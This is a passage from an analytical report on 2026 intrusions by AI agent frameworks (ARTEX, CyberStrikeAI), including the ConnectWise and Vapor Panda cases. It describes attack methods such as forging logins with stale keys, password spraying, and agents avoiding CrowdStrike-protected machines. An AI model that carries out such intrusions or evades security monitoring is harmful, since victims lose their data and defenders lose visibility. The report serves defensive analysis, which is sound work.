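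The press accounts differ in how firmly they describe the connection. Geller calls the other seven cases "likely AI-enabled attacks", while Industrial Cyber Brief reports that Microsoft suspects the use of similar tools. Neither counts all eight cases as CyberStrikeAI intrusions, and only the one at the provider has a known link to CyberStrikeAI. The eight cases could be the work of anywhere from one to eight operators.

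## Other intrusions that used the frameworks

Microsoft's analysis of the provider covers one network in detail. Investigators have published fewer details about other intrusions that involved CyberStrikeAI or ARTEX, though some were much larger. The figures for these intrusions are easy to misread because an attacker can target an organization without getting in, or log in without doing anything traceable afterward. The most reliable figures count confirmed compromises, where investigators saw activity after a successful break-in.

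### FortiGate firewalls

The earliest case predates ARTEX. Amazon's threat intelligence team reported in February 2026 that an attacker had got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The American company Fortinet makes these firewalls. An intruder who can administer a firewall can read its settings, learn how the network behind it is laid out, and often recover passwords for remote access.

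Amazon described the attacker as Russian-speaking, motivated by money and not very skilled, possibly one person or a small group. The attacker looked for firewall login pages left open to the internet and tried common passwords on accounts with no second login step, so they didn't need a flaw in the firewalls. They used commercial language models to help write the tools and plan the attacks.

In some networks the attacker also took credentials from the user directory and looked for backup servers. Ransomware gangs often target backups first so that victims can't restore their files, and Amazon thought the attacker might have been preparing to deploy ransomware. When a network was better defended, the attacker tended to give up and try an easier one.

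Amazon could describe the campaign in such detail because the attacker had left a server open to the internet. The server held attack plans written by AI, victims' firewall settings and the source code of the attacker's tools.

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, made the link to CyberStrikeAI. In March it reported that a server from Amazon's investigation had been running CyberStrikeAI and had exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices. Like Microsoft's evidence at the provider, this finding doesn't show which steps the framework carried out. Amazon's account is mostly about commercial models and the scripts the attacker made with them, so CyberStrikeAI may have played only a small part.

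The figure of 600 is a count of devices, and one organization can own several. Access to a firewall also does not by itself give control of the network behind it, which the attacker gained in only some cases.

### South Korean financial institutions

ARTEX became widely known through attacks on banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October, the day before Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub.

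The attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. CrowdStrike also reports that they took data, so the outcome is clearer here than at the internet provider.

The FBI doesn't say how many institutions lost data or how the 67,000 people were divided among them. It cites three references for the figure, so the number probably comes from published research rather than the FBI's own investigation.

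It is also unclear how much of the work ARTEX did, from the first scan to the copying of data. The FBI's list of techniques combines what investigators have seen in ARTEX attacks generally, and only the theft is specific to South Korea.

CrowdStrike called the attacker unknown. Arete, a company that helps organizations respond to break-ins, attributes the attacks to a group called Storm-3358. The two descriptions are compatible, because a "Storm" name doesn't identify the people in a group or their country. Microsoft gives these names to groups that are still developing and may later receive a permanent name. Such a name may mean only that analysts think the same people were behind several pieces of activity.

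The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated, which sets them apart from the two Chinese campaigns that followed in October.

CrowdStrike learned of the campaign by finding infrastructure associated with it (the servers and other systems that attackers work from). An attacker's server may show investigators several victims at once, while a victim's own records cover only that victim.

### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

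ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage computer systems for other businesses. One of its products, Cloud Backup, copies the data that customers keep in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service. Each organization has its own area of Microsoft 365, called a tenant. Backup software has to read the data in a tenant, so customers give it broad access in advance.

The software logs in with an application identity, an account for a program instead of a person. Anyone who controls that identity can try to enter every tenant that trusts it. In mid-October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 took control of several such identities, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026).

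Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and usually steals data from organizations' cloud services. Microsoft considers it aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group had been using ARTEX since at least September against hundreds of organizations in fields from aerospace to law.

Before the ConnectWise attack, Storm-0940 had tried a cruder method called password spraying. This means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, so that repeated failures don't lock any one of them. Over four days ending on 14 October, the group targeted 327 accounts in eight organizations, and Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins. The campaign failed, and the group turned to ConnectWise the next day.

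ARTEX-style automation produced 151,000 guesses, but they didn't open the accounts. A supplier's credentials then gave the group a possible way into thousands of organizations. Those credentials would have been just as useful to an attacker working by hand, though using them on so many tenants would have taken much longer.

According to Microsoft, ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, its password spraying, and its misuse of applications inside the customers' tenants. In some tenants, the agents explored the user directory, changed which accounts belonged to privileged groups, and added their own credentials to applications. An added credential can let an intruder return after the owner has replaced the original.

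#### The 2,250 tenants

Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to reach more than 2,250 tenants", which doesn't make clear whether the group got into them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) describes the finding as attempted sign-ins at that many tenants, with further activity in some of them.

The FBI's alert has circulated in two versions. One says the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) repeated that phrase almost unchanged on 17 November. Two days later Hays Post, a local news site, published the other version as *FBI warning* (2026), which says the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins". The surrounding text is the same in both versions, and a local site would have little reason to rewrite one technical phrase.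 The FBI therefore probably corrected the sentence within a week of publishing it, which makes "attempted sign-ins" the better wording to use.

The first version wrongly described all 2,250 targets as victims. Microsoft hasn't said how many customers the group compromised, so the confirmed number could be a handful or several hundred. Microsoft found activity after login in "multiple" customer environments, but cautioned that a successful login doesn't necessarily mean the group saw or stole any data.

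#### How fast it was

Microsoft also reported a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. At that rate, trying each of the 2,250 tenants once would take less than a minute, so a large number of targets doesn't necessarily mean the attackers put in much effort.

Kapko's article gives the same number for the peak rate of failed logins in the earlier password spraying and for the pace at which Storm-0940 reached the ConnectWise customers. The two peaks could have been equally high, but it seems more likely that one measurement was used for both. The peak was also far above the average for the password spraying, since 151,000 failed logins over the four days is about 26 per minute.

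The FBI's often-repeated figure of under three hours from first targeting to privileged access seems to come from the same research. IntelFusions reports it as Microsoft's finding about multiple Storm-0940 attacks, and the FBI's alert cites the same source for both the figure and the ConnectWise case. The figure therefore probably describes one group's faster attacks on cloud services rather than the usual speed of ARTEX.

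Microsoft was well placed to investigate because it runs the service the attackers were logging in to and can see sign-ins across all its customers. Sign-in records can show that one source is trying thousands of tenants, and how quickly, but it's hard to tell from them which program sent the requests. Kapko doesn't explain how Microsoft recognized ARTEX. Microsoft found that the group used the same infrastructure for the password spraying and the attack on ConnectWise customers.

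ConnectWise reported unauthorized application identities on 17 October and suspended Cloud Backup. According to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026), the service was fully restored on 28 October. Customers lost the service for up to 11 days, whether or not the group had entered their tenants.

### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) made a second Chinese campaign public eight days after Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a group it first identified in February 2021. The group overlaps with one the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

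Over 11 days starting on 17 October, Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and, in one European country, the presidency, the prime minister's office, and defence and intelligence bodies. One set of attacks targeted 19 American organizations, including pharmaceutical, semiconductor and nuclear ones. The group also targeted telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines.

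The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person set their goals and stepped in at certain decisions, writing instructions in Chinese. CrowdStrike had not seen this group use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets grew when it started using them. CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled by hand, and doesn't think the group's purpose changed.

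#### Nine victims or 140

The most striking number in the coverage comes from the headline of Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, which has the group compromising 140 sensitive targets in 11 days. The Hacker News and Zorz instead report confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organizations. All of these figures come from CrowdStrike, and they measure different things:

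- The group targeted more than 200 organizations.
- About 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed compromises or cases where CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.
- At nine organizations, CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity, including the installation of a backdoor called BloodAlchemy.
- At least 12 other organizations faced password spraying or searches for working credentials.

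Kapko's article explains the 70%, but the headline omits the moderate confidence. In intelligence work, "moderate confidence" usually means the evidence is credible but not strong or well corroborated enough to be conclusive. The 140 therefore combines known and probable victims, and CrowdStrike hasn't published how many are in each group.

The two counts may also cover different stages of an intrusion. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Kapko that it takes the group very little to exploit targets in bulk and leave a web shell on each. An organization with a web shell and no further activity has suffered a successful intrusion, but it wouldn't be counted among the nine.

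Each figure could be wrong in a different direction. Nine is a minimum, because CrowdStrike sees most clearly inside networks that run its security software and may have missed post-exploitation elsewhere. The agents were also apparently trying to avoid detection by CrowdStrike. The FBI's list of ARTEX activity includes a search for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's Falcon software, and *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes Vapor Panda's agents as deliberately avoiding protected machines.

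The figure of 140 could be too high if it relies on the agents' own records, because Check Point found that ARTEX agents sometimes mistake failures for successes. CrowdStrike recovered some of these records but hasn't said that it used them to count intrusions.

Nine compromises are confirmed so far, and the total may be as high as about 140. The nine and the 12 together make 21 organizations, and little is public about the other 180 or so targets.

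CrowdStrike has described a few of the victims, reporting extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely compromise of a third, and a compromise of an interior ministry in the Middle East, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

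#### The recovered transcripts

Vapor Panda ran ARTEX from a server, the controller, that was intermittently open to the internet. The server exposed the group's tools, its files on targets and transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts are much better evidence than a victim's servers could provide, because they record the instructions and the model's responses as well as the resulting commands.

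One transcript concerns a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained the keys the server uses to check that a login is genuine. The body had apparently not replaced them since. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for remote access to the network. It combined these settings with a key that the operator said came from a May 2024 email leak, and got into the internal network.

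The operator already had the directory and the leaked key, both more than two years old. A group that has been stealing data since 2021 may hold a great deal of similar material, most of it never used because nobody had time to check what still worked. Agents can do that checking with little human effort. The Greek case suggests that old leaks have become more dangerous, even if the attackers' techniques haven't changed.

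At a pharmaceutical company, the agent gained access to the cloud service by combining two weaknesses: a login system that accepted unsigned claims about a user's identity, and a flaw in how an application read a common data format. It then obtained a role in the cloud service that could send administrative commands to thousands of machines, and eventually recovered an enterprise-wide administrator account.

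In another intrusion, the agents found a service that controlled a company's production systems and required no login. Both weaknesses would have been serious even without AI, and Meyers told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new.

The FBI's alert lists several of the same techniques, including the forged administrator login with old keys. But the alert came out two weeks after CrowdStrike's report and may just repeat it.

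The FortiGate attacker and the operators whose databases Check Point examined also left servers open. The public cases may therefore overrepresent careless attackers.

#### Commands and tokens

In the 15 years that CrowdStrike has tracked intruders who type commands by hand, they have usually entered up to 40 an hour. Meyers told Kapko that the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX.

Kapko also reports requests as often as every ten seconds, which would be only 360 an hour. The two figures could both be right if several agents were working at once, since four or five at that pace would produce around 1,500 commands an hour. Parallel work would also explain how the group could pursue many targets.

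The number of commands is a poor measure of progress, though. A person who knows a system may need one command where an agent needs ten, and an agent that has misunderstood a problem can issue hundreds without getting closer to solving it. People also use scripts, which run many commands after a single typed line. The figures show that the agents were much more active than a person at a keyboard, but the agents didn't necessarily achieve 37 times as much.

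The token count has a similar limitation, because it counts the same text repeatedly. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so a framework resends the relevant history with each new one. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion input tokens, or about a billion English words by the usual rule of thumb. If an average request contained 50,000 tokens, that would amount to 28,000 requests. The planners were clearly used heavily, but how much new information they processed is unknown. The count also excludes the worker agents.

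CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. These figures cover all the agentic attacks it observed, including the Vapor Panda campaign. The company was learning what such attacks look like during those weeks, so better recognition could account for some of the increase.

Trent writes that for most of 2026, stories about agentic attacks came mainly from laboratories or concerned single intrusions. The scale of the FortiGate campaign makes it an early exception, but its attacker seems to have used AI mostly as an assistant. Vapor Panda is the better-documented example of one operator directing many agents against many organizations.

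Kapko reports that the campaign was separate from Storm-0940's, though both groups used ARTEX in October. CrowdStrike took the two campaigns as a sign that the framework was becoming more popular among Chinese groups.

### Education networks in Africa and Latin America

On 2 November, Kaspersky published its account of the CyberStrikeAI campaign against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. The campaign was smaller than Vapor Panda's, but Zorz's account of it gives a fuller timeline of an intrusion, including what happened before the attackers used the framework.

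The attackers first broke in by hand, through a compromised database server. They looked around for about a day, did nothing for two weeks, and then installed an implant that CyberStrikeAI could work through. The language model ran on the attackers' own server, where it planned the next steps and wrote commands for the implant to carry out.

Within two minutes of the installation, the framework had set up a way to get back in and collected basic information about the machine. It then spent about five hours mapping the domain, the group of users and computers managed together in a Windows network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords from several of them and exported a database, all in less than an hour.

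The attackers also gained control of domain administrator accounts. Someone with such an account can usually read files, create users and change settings on any machine in the domain. At a university, the domain could include staff and student accounts across the whole institution. Zorz doesn't say how many institutions this happened to.

The operation took three to four days from the installation to the compromise of the administrator accounts. The stages with reported times add up to only about six hours, so for most of those days the framework was apparently idle or doing work the account doesn't describe. The whole intrusion lasted more than two weeks from the first break-in.

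The timeline also allows a rare comparison, within a single operation, between a day of manual reconnaissance and five hours of automated mapping. The comparison is rough, because what the attackers learned on the first day may have made the automated mapping easier, and the two stages may have differed in scope.

An institution that noticed the break-in during the two-week pause could have removed the attackers before any agent was involved.

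Kaspersky didn't attribute the campaign to a known group. Several details suggest a Chinese-speaking operator, including Chinese comments in the scripts and the use of a Chinese online service. The attackers' server also restarted mostly during business hours, presumably in Chinese time. The comments are weak evidence by themselves, since an attacker can copy code from anyone and CyberStrikeAI has a Chinese developer. The restarts are somewhat stronger evidence because they reflect when somebody was at work. Zorz reports no apparent connection between the campaign and Vapor Panda.

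### The five cases compared

| Case | Attacker | Targets | Known outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 (CyberStrikeAI) | Russian-speaking and financially motivated | Firewalls with exposed login pages | Access to more than 600 devices in over 55 countries; deeper intrusions in some networks | The attacker's open server; its traffic with FortiGate devices |
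| South Korean finance, reported in October (ARTEX) | Unknown to CrowdStrike; Storm-3358 according to Arete | Financial institutions | Theft of data on about 67,000 people | Infrastructure associated with the campaign |
| ConnectWise, October (ARTEX) | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | More than 2,250 tenants | Activity after login in "multiple" tenants, with no total published | Microsoft's observations of logins and later activity |
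| Vapor Panda, October (ARTEX) | Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organizations | Nine confirmed compromises; up to about 140 possible | The group's exposed controller and agent transcripts |
| Education networks, reported in November (CyberStrikeAI) | Unknown, probably Chinese-speaking | Institutions in several African and Latin American countries | Control of domain administrator accounts and export of a database | Kaspersky's analysis of the implant, scripts and server activity |

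## How the frameworks spread and what removal achieved

The attack on ConnectWise's customers and the Vapor Panda campaign both took place after Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub. The removal couldn't stop either, because operators run ARTEX on their own servers and don't need GitHub once they have a copy. ThreatBook removed CyberStrikeAI seven weeks after ARTEX disappeared, when many people already had copies of CyberStrikeAI too.

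### ARTEX

The FBI dates the release of ARTEX to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. The two dates may be only days apart, since the FBI estimates that the project gained 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars within ten weeks, and ten weeks before its removal was 30 July. A star is roughly a bookmark, so it shows interest in a project but not necessarily use. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, within weeks of its release whichever date is correct.

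On 8 October, Autumn-27, whom The Wall Street Journal has identified as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, posted a statement on GitHub. According to Greig, the developer wrote that malicious actors had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer also announced that ARTEX would go closed source, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

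That could only apply to future versions. Anyone on GitHub can fork a public project, creating an independent copy that survives if the original is removed. The FBI lists forks, translated versions, archived copies and mirrors on other code-sharing sites among the places where ARTEX remains available. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day the original was removed. By 24 November, the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, around ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. On 20 November, people were forking it about once every two minutes, a rate of 720 a day.

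The FBI lists a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, separately from the community forks, while The Hacker News counts "ARTEX-Pro" among the renamed forks. ARTEX PRO could be the closed-source successor that Autumn-27 announced, or a modified copy that somebody else is selling.

The people who redistribute ARTEX don't hide it. Cox (2026) spoke to several of them for *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, whose title quotes their argument for carrying on. The title of Cox's *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026) quotes another answer.

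YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one of these copies contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it. The copy was a Docker image, a package that lets people run a program without installing its parts separately. An authorized tester who ran it might have given a stranger the client's passwords and a list of the client's security weaknesses. Even a copy without a backdoor isn't entirely safe to run, because the systems that ARTEX targets can attack it in turn, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026).

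### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is the older of the two. The developer Ed1s0nZ first put its code on GitHub on 8 November 2025, according to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. Few people seem to have run it at first. *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* reports that Team Cymru saw it on just 21 IP addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026, most of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong. One of the few operators was apparently the FortiGate attacker.

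Team Cymru also looked into the developer, Ed1s0nZ, whose GitHub profile had mentioned an award for contributions to a Chinese national vulnerability database overseen by the Ministry of State Security. Ed1s0nZ later deleted the mention, which Team Cymru suspects was an attempt to hide the connection. The award suggests that Ed1s0nZ had reported software flaws to a body under the ministry, but it is much weaker evidence that the ministry had any connection to CyberStrikeAI.

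The tool's public release quickly raised concern. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*, which reproduces a March 2026 article, warned that CyberStrikeAI was making complex attacks easier by putting so many offensive tools in a single public project. ThreatBook still bought it in late September, half a year after researchers had publicly linked it to the firewall campaign. The project's front page told users to run it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, but a notice on a free download can do little to enforce that.

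On 26 November, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing the open-source version immediately. It said attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, at speeds and on a scale "that were recently unimaginable". ThreatBook is replacing it with a closed-source edition that has more features and is available only to "verified enterprises". The abuse was real, but the decision also removed the free alternative to ThreatBook's commercial product.

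CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, according to The Hacker News. Those figures come from an archived page dated 10 October, so both may have been higher by late November. Some forks are still online, and ThreatBook has advised users to question whether these copies are safe and reliable. Attackers who don't trust a fork have other options, such as the renamed build of ARTEX that the intruder at the internet provider moved to.

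### Counting the consoles

Most estimates of ARTEX's spread are counts of exposed consoles, which anyone on the internet can reach. Several companies scan the internet continuously and store what they find. Every build of ARTEX, including the translation and the renamed forks, displays the same icon in the browser tab, so researchers can search the stored scans for it. The security company Intezer did this with scans from 1 June to 24 November, and The Hacker News published the results.

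Two earlier counts came out on 5 November, one from Check Point and the other from the internet-scanning company Censys. Lake (2026) gives the Censys count in *ARTEX*.

| What the researchers counted | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point | Check Point, 5 November | 2,557 |
| Systems with a live, public copy | Check Point, 5 November | 1,608 |
| Systems with an exposed copy | Lake, 5 November | 1,465 |
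| Exposed consoles since 1 June | Intezer, to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Consoles first seen after the removal | Intezer, to 24 November | 7,596 |
| Consoles online in the final week | Intezer, to 24 November | About 4,200 |

Check Point and Censys counted similar numbers of live copies, which makes both counts more credible. Greig credits the FBI's "over 1,600" to Censys, though it fits Check Point's count better.

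The table's totals of 2,557 and 8,427 are less than three weeks apart, but the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. After the removal, Intezer found between 900 and 1,300 new consoles each week. Even at the lower rate, its total would have reached about 4,400 by 5 November, far more than Check Point reported that day. Check Point may have stopped counting a couple of weeks before it published, or used a stricter test for what counts as ARTEX.

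#### Before and after the removal

Intezer's weekly figures are the best evidence of the removal's effect because they use one method for the whole period. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down but "the opposite happened".

The removal did not stop the spread, but it is harder to say whether it made things worse. Intezer had already found 831 consoles by 8 October, nearly all new since the end of August, so ARTEX was spreading quickly while the original was still online. CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean attacks had come out the day before, and the ConnectWise and Vapor Panda campaigns brought more publicity later that month. People may have sought out ARTEX because of the news, because it was suddenly forbidden, or because they already planned to try it.

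The English translation accounts for less of the growth than its popularity on GitHub suggests. Among the consoles whose page title Intezer could read, 80% had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. If those proportions hold for all 8,427 consoles, about 1,600 were in English, while the translation had more than four times that many forks. Forking takes one click, and many people who forked the translation probably either never ran it or ran it in private. Most of the consoles that appeared after the removal must have come from Chinese-language copies. Their operators weren't necessarily Chinese, since anyone can install a Chinese build.

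#### Who runs them

The Hacker News cautions that many exposed consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, authorized testers who imitate real attackers. Security companies had good reason to install ARTEX in October, when their customers were asking about it. Intezer also counted by internet address, so an operator who moves a console to a new server appears twice. Attackers often change servers to get around blocking, which could inflate the total considerably.

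The typical console stayed reachable for only eight days, which could mean that a curious student lost interest or that an intruder kept moving. But 1,458 consoles, 17% of the total, stayed up for 30 days or more. That share is partly limited by the data, which ended before consoles that first appeared after 25 October could reach 30 days. Probably more than a third of the earlier consoles lasted that long, so a good number of operators were doing more than trying out the program.

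The counts also leave out installations behind firewalls or on private networks, according to the FBI, which expects the real total to be significantly higher. Operators who want to stay hidden have good reason to restrict access to the console. The number of attackers using ARTEX could be far below 8,427 or, less plausibly, above it.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of more than 1,400 exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools. This is only a rough indication of how the copies are used. Authorized testers use some of the same tools, so the tenth may include legitimate work, and it leaves out attackers who keep their other tools on a separate server. The word "leaked" in the headline is misleading, because the copies' own operators had left them reachable.

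The variety of known attackers is better evidence of criminal adoption than the number of consoles. Besides the groups behind the South Korean, ConnectWise and Vapor Panda attacks, Greig mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions and Amazon's research into several separate groups linked to China. In one operation that Amazon described, attackers used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys, so they had little reason to worry about what the models cost.

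According to The Hacker News, ARTEX is also far more widely deployed than its rivals, although it is the newest. Intezer's totals for two rivals, PentAGI and Cairn, are too low because both were online before Intezer's data began, but the undercount looks too small to explain ARTEX's lead.

### The Swiss and Italian warnings

On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks using AI agents. The victims, from at least two sectors, included critical infrastructure operators. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reports that the attackers used "Agentic Offensive Frameworks" and that every attack known to the agency had succeeded.

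The head of the agency, Florian Schütz, gave slightly different figures two days later. There had been five attacks, four of them successful, and none had caused significant disruption (EconoTimes, *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches*, 2026). Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded (Constantin, *Swiss cyber chief*, 2026). The failed attack presumably came to light after the first announcement.

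The four-in-five success rate is weak evidence of how often such attacks work. Organizations are much more likely to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt, and it usually takes an investigation to find out that an agent was involved. The NCSC didn't name the framework behind the attacks. It mentions ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of agents reachable over the internet, and says the number of such agents has "almost doubled" since October. That is slower growth than Intezer found for ARTEX alone, perhaps because the Swiss figure also covers older frameworks that were already common.

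Italy's national incident response team issued its warning in the same week. The Hacker News quotes its conclusion that agents let attackers, "even those with little structure", reach a level of effectiveness that used to depend on the skill of the people involved. Because the team based this on campaigns it had observed, it is one of the more direct official statements that frameworks help weaker attackers. However, the passage gives no figures, and a small group can still include skilled people.

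### The dispute over open release

Security researchers were arguing about whether to publish hacking tools long before language models existed. Supporters of publication say defenders need the tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. The NCSC accepts part of this argument. It warns about AI agents but, in the same notice, describes them as useful to security specialists and urges companies to test their own systems regularly. Many organizations can't afford to hire people to do this very often.

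The best evidence on this side is ARTEMIS, which outperformed nearly all the professionals in the university test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* also made its code public, so a college with a similar network and a tiny security budget could run it to look for flaws. Someone would still have to weed out the false findings and repair the real ones. The result shows that this kind of software can help defenders, but it isn't evidence that ARTEX has helped them.

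Supporters of open release can also argue that removal mainly hurts legitimate users. A security company will hesitate to run an unofficial fork on a client's network, particularly after the backdoored copy. An attacker may hesitate too, but isn't accountable to a client. And if the code is already everywhere, as the people Cox interviewed maintain, deleting one copy changes very little.

The case against publication is that a free framework helps attackers who could never have built one. The FBI and Cisco Talos both warn of this, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) tells a general audience much the same. Defenders get the same software but benefit from it more slowly. After a test, the owner of a system has to confirm each weakness, find someone to fix it and often wait for a convenient time to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one weakness that still works.

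The known cases support only part of this. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda had been breaking into organizations for years before they used ARTEX, so they are examples of capable groups doing more rather than beginners succeeding. The FortiGate attacker is a better example of a weak attacker reaching many targets, but CyberStrikeAI may have contributed little to that campaign. The cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined made no money.

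Both sides can point out that copies remain after a tool is taken down. This makes removal look pointless, but it also makes the original decision to publish far more serious, since nobody can reverse it. Autumn-27 and ThreatBook both acted after the copies had spread, so their experience is evidence about late removals, not about whether keeping ARTEX private in July would have prevented any attacks. Other groups might have built their own frameworks or used an older public one, though probably with more effort and some delay.

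ThreatBook's new closed edition for verified customers is a compromise. Criminals can get around such controls. Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating intruders, has long been sold under similar restrictions, yet criminals have used pirated copies for years. The restrictions still make a tool harder to get than a free download, and they let the seller refuse suspicious buyers.

The benefits of open release are harder to measure than the harm. Investigators publish figures for consoles, targets and stolen records, but a company that uses ARTEX to find and fix a weakness has little reason to tell anyone.

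## How much the AI does and how much people do

An operator can give ARTEX an objective and leave it running overnight, or steer it every few minutes. The victim would have trouble telling which had happened and might not know an AI was involved. How much an investigator can say about the AI's role therefore depends on whose records they have.

### Why AI use is hard to prove

ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so victims won't find an ARTEX program on their machines, as The Hacker News points out. The victim's logs record only what arrives from outside, such as login attempts, web requests and commands. A command looks the same in a log whether a person or a language model wrote it.

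Sophos, a British security company with more than 625,000 customers, found in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that proving AI use in an attack "remains operationally difficult". In many incidents, the AI's help doesn't appear in the data that security products collect. Sophos concluded that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly show.

Some attacks that use AI leave traces in the victim's network traffic. Sophos describes LameHug, a malicious program that used an online language model to write commands for each machine it infected. The infected machine had to contact the model's provider, and that traffic was one of the few reliable signs of the attack. With ARTEX, the attacker's server contacts the model, so these requests don't pass through the victim's network.

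Investigators often have to rely on behaviour instead. In its December notice, the FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as typical of AI agents. None of these is conclusive, since a well-written script can try a stolen password within a second of finding it. The FBI also notes that ARTEX traffic may contain the word "artex" in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website. The word is a useful clue, but its absence means little because attackers can change the label.

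Sophos got its own best evidence because an attacker was careless. In May 2026 it discovered a rogue device in a customer's network, where about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents had produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 ways to avoid detection. The operator, whom Sophos calls STAC6994, later deployed ransomware and stole data. If the attacker had kept the device elsewhere, Sophos might have seen only the finished malware, in which it found no sign of AI.

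Exposed consoles and agent transcripts help because they come from the attacker's side. They have gaps of their own, though.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's logs | Which actions reached the victim, and when | Whether a person, a script or a model chose them |
| Contact with an attacker's console | That the attacker was running a framework | Which steps the framework carried out |
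| A framework's database or transcripts | The operator's instructions and the agents' responses | What the operator did elsewhere, and whether the reported successes were real |
| A model supplier's records | What an attacker asked the model to do | What happened on the victim's network, and any use of other suppliers' models |

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the company's own records to examine 832 accounts it banned from Claude, its AI model, for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study chose accounts with enough detail to classify what the users had done. The period ended before ARTEX existed, and ARTEX's operators seem to prefer Chinese models, so the study covers a somewhat different group of attackers.

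Most of the evidence in this field comes from companies that sell defences. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Check Point and Sophos all gain customers when attacks look alarming, and they publish the cases that their own products and researchers happen to find. The official warnings are not fully independent either, since the FBI's November alert cites outside research for its main statements about ARTEX's speed, its need for human help and its value to beginners. The December notice also draws on the FBI's own investigations.

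Commercial interest can favour understatement as well as exaggeration. Sophos mainly concludes that AI speeds up familiar attacks without changing the fundamentals, which suits a company whose products detect familiar attacks. CISA has nothing to sell and came to much the same view, so the conclusion is more credible than it would be from Sophos alone. Microsoft's caution about the internet provider is credible because a bolder claim would have made a better story.

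### Autonomy

Sophos sorts attacks by how much the AI does. In an AI-generated attack, a person asks a model for something, such as a script, and uses the result by hand. In an AI-augmented attack, software consults a model while the attack is under way, as LameHug did. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and the AI acts on it. The question about ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI is how much the operator does after setting the goal.

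Decipher writes that the operation at the internet provider "autonomously configured a peer server as an internal relay". Microsoft, however, judged that AI assistance sped up the cycle of failing and retrying but said the evidence does not establish full autonomy, according to ThreatRoundup.

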